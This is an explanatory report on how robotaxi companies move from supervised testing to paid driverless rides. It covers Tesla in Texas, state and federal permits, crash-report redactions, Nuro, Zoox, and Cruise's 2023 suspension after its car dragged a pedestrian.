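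The best argument for Tesla's order is that by the time it tested empty cars, it had carried paying passengers for six months and had seen where they wanted to go, how they found their cars and what they complained about. But an employee had ridden with them and could step in if a passenger panicked or left a door open. Tesla let ordinary customers ride without an employee 39 days after Musk confirmed the empty tests. In Phoenix, Waymo ran empty cars for about a year and a half before it carried a few hundred early riders without a driver.

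Shortly before the empty tests became public, Musk said that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved" and that Tesla was "just going through validation". Kothari (2025), in *Tesla Is Finally Letting Robotaxis Drive Solo In Austin*, noted that Musk expected the monitors to be gone in about three weeks. Removing them took about six weeks for the first few cars and eight months for the rest of Austin. Musk did not say what result would count as passing validation, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay came from failed tests, extra caution or an unrealistic forecast.

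Tesla later published mileage for cars without an employee aboard. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported 380,000 miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September. By then, Tesla was covering 50,000 miles every three or four days. It had driven most of its first 50,000 miles either in tests before 22 January, the extent of which it did not disclose, or after that date, while it was selling rides in the same cars.

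On 2 December, Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether this included miles with monitors or testing before the paid service began. The total therefore can't be compared directly with September's figure of one million or with Waymo's rider-only total.

### Why Texas allowed it

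When Tesla's service began, Texas had no staged permits. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, which took effect in September 2017, let a car drive itself whether or not a human was inside. The car had to carry a recording device, meet federal standards, be registered and insured, and be able to obey traffic law. The act set no minimum mileage and did not distinguish between testing, free rides and paid rides. It also barred cities from adding their own rules.

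Tesla obtained a state permit as a ride-hailing company, which ran until 6 August 2026. The permit covered rides with or without a safety driver, according to CBT News' *Texas clears Tesla for statewide robotaxi ride-hailing*. Tesla therefore did not have to go back to the licensing department when it removed the monitors.

In 2025, the Texas Legislature passed a stricter law, *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires companies to hold a state authorization before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the requirement became enforceable only on 28 May 2026, 90 days after the final rules took effect, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. By then, Tesla had been selling rides without an employee aboard for four months.

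To get an authorization, a company must:

- state that its cars can obey traffic law, reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and meet the equipment, registration and insurance rules;
- give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan that tells emergency crews how to contact the company's support staff, recognise whether the system is driving, and tow the car;
- report material changes within 30 days, including each car it adds.

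If the application is complete, TxDMV must approve it. There is no fee, and the authorization does not expire. The law does not require test miles or a safety case. Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history, but TxDMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that the statute did not allow it to demand this.

Texas clearly requires authorization once a commercial service carries a passenger in a car with no employee aboard. That could include a free ride, if the ride served the company's business. The statute defines a human driver as someone in the car who controls all or part of the driving task, including watching the road. A safety monitor with a stop button arguably fits that definition, so a company might be able to sell monitored rides without authorization. An empty test car carries neither passengers nor goods, so it also seems to need no authorization.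 The City of Austin asked whether companies that are new to Texas or have not yet deployed must have an authorization before they test and map on Texas roads, and TxDMV answered that it "depends on the facts".

A remote driver does not count as a human driver in Texas, because the definition covers only people in the car.

TxDMV can restrict or withdraw an authorization if a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the company asks for a hearing after a final decision and does not get one within 60 days, it automatically gets its authorization back. The department has said it is unlikely to act on less serious cases, so a robotaxi that blocks a bus for 20 minutes is a matter for the police, who can cite the company for a traffic violation. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated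 Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes the public complaint process that the department opened in June.

Tesla received its authorization on 14 May 2026, according to a copy of the state register in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026). Waymo had received one nine days earlier, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Waymo* (2026). Parameter listed three other robotaxi fleets in the state's records at the end of May: Avride with 317 vehicles, Nuro with 47 and Zoox with 35. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists sixteen companies with emergency plans on file, including several truck developers, but having a plan on file does not by itself mean a company is authorized.

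So far, the register has been useful mainly for its official count of cars. Musk had forecast 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025. Five months after that deadline, Tesla had 42 in all of Texas and Waymo had 577, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

| Texas register | End of May 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 29 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
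| Tesla | 42 | 314, of which 45 Cybercabs | 1,107 Cybercabs alone |
| Waymo | 577 | 736 | Not reported |

The last Tesla figure comes from *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Hale also found that riders had logged only 518 of those Cybercabs. Tesla had added 285 to the register on a single day that week. The register counts cars that a company may use, so its total can be much higher than the number in service.

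Texas defines an automated vehicle as Level 4 or 5, so Tesla had to certify its fleet at that level, and the state accepts the company's own rating. Quartz (2026) pointed out that Tesla had described most of its cars to regulators as Level 2, which is driver assistance, and had not explained how it reached the new rating. Both ratings can be correct, because the level depends on what the company designed the system to do, and a system sold to a driver who must watch the road is designed for a different use than a robotaxi's.

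In the San Francisco Bay Area, by contrast, Tesla's ride service has kept a person behind the wheel. As of January 2026, Tesla had not applied for a California permit to test without one, and at the end of May it still lacked the approvals it needs to sell autonomous rides there.

### Crash reports and what Tesla left out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01. Under the order, companies must report crashes in which an automated driving system was driving at the time or shortly before. Each report has fixed fields, including one for the type of operator, and a written narrative. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential business information.

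Tesla redacted the narrative in every crash report until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed. It had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact its reports fully, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. For ten months, the published report of one crash did not disclose that a person controlling the Tesla remotely had driven it into a fence.

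The redactions also hid facts favourable to Tesla. Electrek, which has sharply criticised Tesla's robotaxi record, concluded from the narratives that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. EVwire listed several in which a scooter, a bus or another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. The average speed was 5.9 mph, and none of the 17 crashes caused major injuries.

Critics had already used the bare count to calculate a crash rate. In February, Fortune reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis would be crashing about four times as often. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 14 crashes the true rate could plausibly lie between one in 34,000 miles and one in 105,000, and even the lower rate is more than twice the human one.

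The definitions probably explain much of it. According to Fortune, Tesla's reports for that winter included a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph and another that backed into a fixed object at 2 mph. Human drivers often wouldn't report such contacts, so many human statistics omit them. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of crash for Tesla and for human drivers, as Waymo's comparison does with crashes involving injuries or airbags. Outsiders could not make that comparison while Tesla kept the crash narratives secret.

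An employee was in the car for all but a few of those 800,000 miles, so the rate is also a poor guide to how the cars perform without one. The federal reports can be only partly sorted by stage.

| Stage | Reported crashes |
|---|---|
| Model Y with a monitor or safety driver aboard | Most of the 17 up to March 2026 |
| Model Y with no one aboard, December 2025 to January 2026 | No separate count |
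| Model Y with passengers and no employee | No separate count; 22 reports for all stages by July 2026 |
| Cybercab in driverless service, September to November 2026 | 4, all at about 5 mph or less |
| Cybercab with a test driver | At least 2, both with injuries |

Electrek found that until the Houston crash, Tesla had either left the operator field blank or listed an operator in the car. A blank could mean an empty driver's seat or an incomplete form, so it doesn't show which stage a crash belongs to.

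Tesla filed eight more crash reports between Fortune's February count and July, and by late July its cars had driven 380,000 miles without an employee aboard. The totals don't show how many of the eight crashes involved those cars. It could be none, or it could be all eight, which would mean one crash every 47,500 miles, a slightly worse rate than the monitored fleet's.

Headlines about Cybercab crashes can easily mix the stages. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, linked eight crashes to the two months since the "fully autonomous" service launched. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four happened in driverless service, at walking pace or little more. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a trained test driver, whose presence, as in Tempe, did not make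 the test safe.

The narratives since May have been much more useful. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026, in which a robotaxi carrying two riders hit a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph. One rider said they had sought medical care. If the car had been empty, the crash would have injured nobody and might never have appeared in the federal data.

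The Texas Tribune reported that NHTSA was investigating why Tesla had failed to report some crashes promptly. Hill and Parkinson (2026) write in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions still limit what the public can learn about crashes involving the driver-assistance systems in Tesla's customer cars.

### Tesla's case and the critics'

Musk's argument for moving quickly is based on the cars Tesla already sells. The Austin Model Ys were mechanically identical to customers' cars and ran a more advanced version of the same software, Full Self-Driving. They used only cameras, while Waymo adds radar and laser sensors. Tesla could therefore draw on an enormous amount of driving by its customers and, if the software worked, turn ordinary cars into robotaxis cheaply. It also kept employees aboard for seven months, removed them from only a few cars at first, and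 limited remote driving to low speeds.

Tesla says that Full Self-Driving has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. But its customers have to watch the road and take over when necessary, so that record reflects both the software and the driver. Waymo's simulations suggested that safety drivers had prevented more than half of the contacts its cars would otherwise have had in 2019. Tesla has not published a comparable analysis of what its monitors prevented. Such an analysis would be the most useful evidence for its decision to remove them.

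Some of the criticism concerns staffing. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Javier Medrano, a former manager in Tesla's testing programme, sued the company in August 2026 for wrongful dismissal and alleged severe understaffing in Houston. No court has yet tested the claim. If it is right, it matters for safety, because a fleet without monitors relies on its remote and recovery staff for everything the software can't do.

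Other complaints are about the driving. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to open the requested investigation. Motorhead argued in November that robotaxi crashes were growing faster than mileage. That would be worrying, although a fleet that moves to new cities and busier streets may crash more often even if its software has not become worse.

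Tesla's growth has strengthened its commercial case. For one week in October, its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and Musk declared victory. Lambert (2026) replied in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationally. Neither figure is evidence of safety, but a crash record is stronger evidence when it covers more miles.

Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about one serious-injury crash every five million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have roughly an 80% chance of covering a million miles without one, so a clean record over Tesla's first million unsupervised miles would have been weak evidence of safety. Over 10 million miles, that driver would average about two. Tesla's record is therefore only now becoming long enough to be informative about serious injuries, provided the company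 discloses how many of those miles its cars drove with no employee aboard.

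## Nuro and Zoox: between the empty car and the first fare

On 24 November 2026, Nuro, Lucid and Uber announced that they had begun testing robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area without a safety driver. They plan to carry employees next and open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is further along. It has carried employees and then the public without a driver, but for most of a year its public rides had to be free because it lacked federal permission to charge. Tesla was already selling rides in Austin when it tested empty cars there, so Nuro and Zoox are better examples of what a company can learn between testing empty cars and charging passengers.

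Lucid builds the Gravity, an electric SUV. Nuro supplies its automated driving system, and Uber designs what passengers see and use. Faisal (2026) reported in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that Uber will also own and operate the fleet.

Uber had already put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets in December 2016, without permits from the California DMV, which ordered them off about a week later (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). It continued testing in Tempe, where one of its cars was in a fatal crash in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Uber later left the self-driving business and is now returning with another company's software.

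### A year with safety drivers

| When | What the partners did or plan to do | Who is in the car |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Drive the Gravity manually | A human driver |
| December 2025 | Begin testing the automated driving system on public roads | Safety driver |
| April 2026 | Begin rides for Uber employees | Safety driver and employees |
| November 2026 | Begin empty-vehicle testing | No one |
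| "In the coming months" | Begin driverless rides for employees | Employees |
| First quarter of 2027 | Open the service | The public |

The launch date has slipped. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported in October that Uber was preparing to offer driverless rides in 2026. Lucid (2026) repeated that target in January, and according to Faisal it still stood in June. A one-quarter delay isn't evidence that the cars drive badly, because approvals or late deliveries could just as easily cause it.

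Nuro tested around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston, always with a safety driver, and by November the fleet had more than 100 cars. But Kothari reported in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that all the cars in the driverless tests have upgraded hardware and software compared with the cars in the previous phase. The supervised miles are therefore partly evidence about an earlier version of the car. How much this matters depends on the upgrades. For example, a new cabin computer would change little, but a new sensor layout would be a good reason to repeat many of the tests.

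Nuro ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas before it removed the safety driver on public roads. According to Faisal, these tests covered encounters with pedestrians and violations of right of way, and Nuro also used large-scale simulation. On a closed course, engineers can repeatedly have a dummy step out in front of a car with no one aboard to intervene, without endangering the public. But because they choose every encounter, they are unlikely to discover a problem they hadn't thought of.

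Nuro says it received its driverless testing permit for the Gravity in April, although some reports give May as the date, which is when the news came out. The permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day and night, at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* (2026). It does not cover the city of San Francisco. Nuro is starting in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. In Houston, the cars still have safety drivers.

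The headline of GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) could also have described Tesla's first Austin service, in which an employee sat in the passenger seat. Kothari's article is clearer because it specifies that the Lucid cars have no human supervisor on board.

### What Nuro needs before a stranger can pay

Nuro needs approvals from both California agencies before it can charge the public for driverless rides. As of early May, it had not applied for either.

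| Approval | What it allows | Nuro's position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DMV driverless testing permit | Empty cars and unpaid passengers | Held |
| CPUC drivered pilot permit | Free public rides with a safety driver | Held |
| CPUC driverless pilot permit | Free public rides without a driver | Not held |
| DMV deployment permit | Operation for a fee | Needed; not applied for |
| CPUC driverless deployment permit | Paid public rides without a driver | Needed; not applied for |

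Nuro held two permits but could not combine them to carry the public without a driver. Nuro (2026) promised in its application for the CPUC permit that a trained safety driver would supervise every trip with passengers. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* called this person a "safety monitor", although a safety driver can steer.

Nuro's deployment authorisation from its delivery years evidently did not cover the new service, since Electrek still counted a deployment permit among the missing approvals. California DMV's *autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* listed the older authorisation as covering the same two counties at all hours in fair weather.

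The DMV's mileage threshold shouldn't be the main obstacle to meeting the first-quarter 2027 date. For a new driverless deployment permit, Nuro would need 50,000 miles of driverless testing, which 100 cars could cover in 50 days by driving ten miles a day each. If the DMV treated the Gravity as a new model under the old authorisation, the threshold would be 25,000 miles, and miles with a safety driver would count. The DMV would also have to review the safety case and wait 30 days after a public notice.

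The CPUC could easily take longer. Waymo waited about eight months for its first permission to charge for driverless rides in California. March ends only 127 days after the announcement of Nuro's driverless tests, so a paid launch by then would need a much faster decision, unless Nuro applied well before the tests began. The partners could instead open with free rides under a driverless pilot permit, as Zoox did in San Francisco. Headline writers might call either the free or the paid service a "public launch".

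### Employees in the back seat

Uber employees have been riding in the Gravity since 13 April 2026. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reported that selected staff could request the cars through the Uber app, with a safety driver at the wheel. Electrek (2026) noted that the public could not yet book them. The rides started more than three weeks before Nuro announced its CPUC permit, so they apparently did not require one.

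Rides with a safety driver are a good way to find out whether the app sends the car to the right entrance, whether passengers recognise it and how long the pickup takes. But if the car stops for no obvious reason, the passenger will ask the driver. Once the driver answers, staff cannot tell whether the passenger could have managed with the car's own equipment.

According to GeekRadar, an image released by Lucid shows the cabin screen displaying a planned right turn across a pedestrian crossing and a message that the car is waiting for pedestrians. Passengers can also contact support or ask the car to pull over. An empty car can display the same message, and engineers can trigger the controls remotely, but this doesn't show whether a passenger would understand either.

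The explanation on the screen has to be correct as well as clear. Suppose the message refers to a pedestrian, but the passenger can see only a cardboard sign tied to a post. The driving log contains the same mistake, because the log and the message come from the same system. Engineers could find the mistake later in the camera footage if they knew where to look, and an employee who reports it can tell them where. The report also shows how a false explanation affects trust, and some passengers might have preferred no explanation.

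**The stop request** is harder to test well, because the passenger wants to get out now and the car has to find somewhere safe to stop. On a fast road with a cycle lane, the nearest suitable place may be 300 metres away. If the car keeps going without a clear response, a worried passenger may press again, pull at the door or call support. An employee can deliberately request a stop at an awkward place, such as just before a railway crossing or in the middle of a left turn. Engineers can then compare where the car stopped with where the employee expected it to stop.

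**Calls for help** involve the passenger, the support worker and whoever can see the car's cameras. A rehearsed call can test the line and the waiting time, while a real one also tests whether a confused passenger can describe the problem. "It won't go" might mean that the car is waiting for a gap, a door is slightly open or the software has failed.

Employee rides also test the three companies' systems together. According to GeekRadar, Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's car divides the braking between its electric motors and its hydraulic brakes. Uber's screen has to show the passenger why the car braked. If the explanation appears late, a passenger may think the car has broken down, even after a smooth stop that would look like a success in an empty car.

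Uber appears to see the next stage similarly. Faisal quotes Samarth Kejriwal, Uber's global head of autonomous mobility, as saying the companies would refine their operations, infrastructure and "in-cabin experience" as they prepared for the first driverless passenger rides.

Still, employees are a poor sample of the public. They include no children, few people in their eighties and probably few who struggle to read an English message on a screen. Most are comfortable with apps and sober when they test. They know a colleague will answer the phone. They may also forgive faults in a product their employer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on, or report trivial ones that a customer would never notice. Uber's staff are probably a somewhat better sample than Nuro's because they did not write the driving software, but they know far more about ride-hailing than most customers.

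Employee testing may also involve too few people to reveal rare passenger behavior. Suppose that one first-time passenger in 500 would get out into a live traffic lane when confused. If 200 employees took a first ride and behaved like the public, the chance that none of them would do this is (1 − 1/500)^200, or 67%. Giving each employee ten rides would add less evidence than it seems, because by the second ride people know what a normal pause feels like. At the same rate, a public service with 10,000 new passengers in its first month would have about 20 such incidents on average.

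Employee rides are therefore much better for finding faults than for estimating how often the public will run into them. One employee who can't open the door is enough to reveal a problem worth fixing, but even if two hundred employees get out safely, a frightened tourist might not.

### A car without a place for a safety driver

Zoox's car has no steering wheel or pedals, and its four passengers sit facing one another, so nobody in it can do a safety driver's job. Zoox developed its driving system in converted Toyota Highlanders, which have ordinary controls and carry safety drivers, and used the purpose-built car for its driverless service.

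Zoox's evidence from the supervised stage comes from a different vehicle. Much of it still applies, such as how well the system recognises a cyclist. But the purpose-built car brakes and turns differently and has different doors, so Zoox had to test those things again without anyone at the controls. This is easier for Nuro, which can use a Gravity at every stage, with or without a person at the wheel.

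The design also affects recovery. If a Gravity gets stuck at the burst water main, an employee who reaches it can get in and drive it away. With a Zoox, staff need a tow truck or another way to move the car.

Zoox began carrying its own employees in the purpose-built car in February 2023, on a short public route between two of its offices in Foster City, south of San Francisco. The route was convenient for first trips because the company controlled both ends and the passengers knew where to wait, but this also made it a weak test of a taxi service. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to people on a waiting list in San Francisco that November. Las Vegas passengers could at first travel only to and from a handful of resorts and entertainment venues, so the early service tested carrying strangers but not a wide choice of destinations.

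### Why the rides were free

Two sets of rules kept Zoox from charging fares, but only the federal rules applied in both cities. These rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, specify how a car's equipment must work and how well the car must protect people in a crash. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve each model before sale. But a company generally may not sell or commercially use a car that does not meet the standards.

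NHTSA wrote many of these standards assuming that a car has a human driver. The braking standard, for example, requires a foot control, and others require mirrors and windscreen wipers. No federal standard sets how well an automated driving system must drive. A company that adds such a system to a compliant car can therefore start a paid service without a federal decision on the system's driving. Waymo did this, but Zoox needed federal permission because its car lacked required equipment.

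Zoox originally certified that its car met the standards, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that claim. The agency closed the inquiry in August 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. Federal law allows such exemptions for purposes including research, training and display. Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that the exemption let Zoox demonstrate its robotaxis on public roads but did not clear it to charge fares. The public could ride for free as part of these demonstrations.

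This line between demonstration and commerce is a little artificial, because a passenger in a free Zoox in Las Vegas faces the same risk as one who pays $15. But free rides cost the company money, which discourages it from running thousands of cars under an exemption meant for demonstrations.

To charge fares, Zoox needed a temporary commercial exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. NHTSA can grant the exemption on the ground that the vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as a car that meets the standards, but it must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Nuro received the first such exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020, but its small delivery vehicle had no seats, so NHTSA did not have to consider the safety of occupants.

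NHTSA granted Zoox's commercial exemption at the end of July 2026. *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (Claims Journal, 2026) described it as approval for limited commercial deployment. The exemption lasts two years, and *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) gives the limit as 2,500 cars a year, or 5,000 in total. By comparison, Waymo already has about 4,000 cars in its fleet, and Uber has committed to buy at least 35,000 Lucid robotaxis over six years, including future midsize models. The limit does not apply to the Lucid Gravity because it keeps its steering wheel and pedals.

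According to Inland News Today, NHTSA attached "an enhanced, adaptable oversight structure" to the exemption. This lets the agency set conditions for Zoox's service that it cannot set in the same way for companies whose cars meet the standards. NHTSA had reason to want such conditions, as its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had written earlier in July that the agency saw "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with the work of police and other emergency crews.

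Zoox may not need an exemption for long, because federal regulators are also moving towards dropping the brake pedal requirement for robotaxis, as Funk reported. If NHTSA changes its standards so that a car like Zoox's complies, the limit on Zoox's fleet would no longer apply. NHTSA would also lose the power to impose the conditions that come with an exemption, unless it put similar ones into a general rule. The pedal requirement is currently one of the few things that subject a robotaxi to federal review before the company starts charging for rides, even though a brake pedal makes little sense in a car with no driver.

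### Las Vegas pays first

Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August 2026 and in other markets as it met state requirements. By late November, Kothari counted Zoox among the few companies in the United States that sell driverless rides. Maxwell reported that Uber had begun offering Zoox rides in Las Vegas the week before.

Zoox had planned to start a paid service in San Francisco in the second half of 2026, but it still needed state approval. In August it held only the CPUC's two pilot permits, which ban fares, and it also needed a DMV deployment permit. The Carscoops headline *Amazon's Zoox Can Now Charge For Rides In A Car* (2026) was correct about federal law but could mislead San Francisco readers into expecting fares immediately.

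### What free and paid rides show

Zoox's first fare in Las Vegas provided no evidence about how well its cars drove, so it should have barely changed a cautious passenger's willingness to ride. The riders and their needs affect what people can learn from each kind of service more than the fare does.

A free service probably attracts a wider range of passengers than a paid one, because some people will try a robotaxi but would never pay for it. They include groups of friends riding for fun, who may fill every seat, film one another, change the destination twice and leave rubbish behind. Free rides are therefore a good test of how the company handles misuse and first-time passengers. A paid service can miss these people, and its complaint rate might fall simply because fares have discouraged the most difficult customers.

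Free rides are poor evidence of demand. A long queue shows that people are curious, but many of them may be tourists who will never return. It is also weak evidence of reliability, since most people tolerate more problems with a free service and can easily take a taxi if it fails. Once Zoox charges, it can see whether local passengers book again at full price when an ordinary Uber is available, which is probably the most useful new information a fare provides.

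Even repeat bookings are mainly evidence of convenience rather than safety. Someone who takes 20 uneventful three-mile rides has travelled only 60 miles, far too few to judge the risk of a serious crash.

The Uber app may change the mix of passengers again. People who install Zoox's own app are already interested in robotaxis, while many Uber customers just want to get somewhere. These customers have had less preparation and may care less about the technology, so their behaviour should be better evidence of how the wider public will use the cars. If the Gravity opens to the public through Uber's app, Nuro will carry such passengers from the start, after trial rides with Uber's own staff.

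Zoox could measure the effect of charging fares in Las Vegas, where it ran the same type of car first for free and then for money. It could compare support calls, stop requests, cancelled trips and injuries per 1,000 rides in the two periods. The software, the service area and the novelty of the service also changed, so the fare might not explain every difference. Zoox could reduce this problem by comparing only first-time riders on the same routes at the same hours, then see whether paying riders demand more of the car than those who ride free.

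## Permission withdrawn: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's freeway service in 2026

A company can also lose a stage it has already reached. In October 2023, the California DMV stopped Cruise from running cars without a safety driver anywhere in the state after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026, the DMV imposed the same restriction on Waymo, but only on freeways. Both companies kept their permits to test with a safety driver, so each fell back to the first stage where its restriction applied.

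### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise's car was the second to hit the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's handling of the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The sequence of events below comes from that report, the California DMV's (2023) suspension order, and Cruise's summary of a study by the engineering consultants Exponent.

1. At about 9:29 p.m., a woman who had entered the crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal paused in a traffic lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her, and its driver fled.
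2. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The car's software had correctly identified and tracked both her and the Nissan. The car braked hard but still hit her.
3. The car came to a complete stop with her underneath.
4. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore began to pull over, when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed put.
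5. The car drove forward about 20 feet, reached 7 mph and dragged her with it. It then stopped for good, apparently because it sensed interference at a wheel.

The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Exponent attributed the collision between the Cruise car and the woman to the Nissan throwing her into the Cruise car's path, but Cruise's software caused the dragging.

Pulling over is one way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it is usually the right response to a minor collision such as a scraped door, because it clears the lane and protects anyone in the car from a second crash. Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a safe place for up to 100 feet or a full block. In this case the car had no need to pull over because it was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. Exponent considered the error a contributing factor,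 not a leading cause.

No employee was in the car, and the DMV's order and Cruise's summary don't mention a passenger, although the car was running under the deployment permit and could have carried one. A safety driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have kept a foot on the brake. A passenger would have had to work out what had happened and find a way to stop the car. The whole movement took about four seconds, if the car sped up and slowed down evenly.

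Cruise's remote assistants had little chance to stop the car from pulling over after the collision. Their centre in Arizona received a recording within seconds. According to an employee's notes of later interviews, one assistant saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car was "already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. If the notes are right, the assistants understood that something was badly wrong, but the car had already started to move.

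### What Cruise told officials and reporters

Early news reports blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the first impact, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. Their press statement, posted at 12:53 a.m. on 3 October, did not mention the dragging. As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, the people who wrote the statement did not yet know about it.

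At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director posted in an internal channel with 77 employees that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people. At 6:45, senior leaders discussed it and decided not to change the public statement. Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, and showing them a video that ended at that point. The team did not stop making this claim until 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

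Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. Staff did this for the San Francisco mayor's transport adviser at 9:05 a.m. and for NHTSA at 10:30. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in either meeting, and the video kept freezing. In Cruise's preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting, the car's second movement was described as the "biggest issue candidly", but the talking points included the sentence "we have not identified a fault".

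Cruise and the California DMV gave conflicting accounts of their meeting that day. The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that it learned of the movement from another government agency. The DMV received the longer footage on 13 October. Cruise employees said they had played the full video, and a forensic review could not determine which version the DMV saw.

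Some evidence counts against a deliberate cover-up. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. Its employees also said they had shown the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that day and discussed the dragging with them. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude.

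That conclusion deserves some caution. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the officials who said that Cruise had misled them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false crash report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

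Engineers at Cruise had also asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people close to or underneath them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and the cars stayed on the road for three more weeks. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. He may have been right, but rarity is a weak reason to keep driving when the company knows that the same software would make the same mistake again.

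### The suspension and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) specified that the suspension did not affect the company's permit for testing with a safety driver.

| Cruise's operation in California | After 24 October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Paid rides without a driver | Suspended |
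| Free rides without a driver | Suspended |
| Empty-vehicle testing | Suspended |
| Testing with a safety driver | Still allowed |

The crash had happened under the deployment permit, so the DMV had to justify suspending driverless testing too. It reasoned that the test cars might also respond dangerously when a pedestrian was hurt. This is sensible, because the woman under the car would have been in the same danger on a test trip as on a paid ride.

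The DMV based the suspensions on its findings that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It added that the omission had made it harder to evaluate the cars effectively and in time. The misrepresentation mattered because California's permit system relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. If a company leaves out the worst four seconds of its worst crash, the DMV has good reason to doubt its other reports.

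The suspension had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but doing so would not pause the suspension. Police could impound any car that broke the order. Earlier in 2023, the DMV had taken the milder step of asking Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars was in an incident with a fire engine on an emergency call, InsideEVs reported.

Cruise then went beyond the DMV's order and paused all of its driving across the country, including cars with safety drivers and cars driven manually. In November, it recalled its software to change how the cars respond after a collision. Vogt and two other senior executives left, and nine more people left in December. According to Fortune (2024), General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees.

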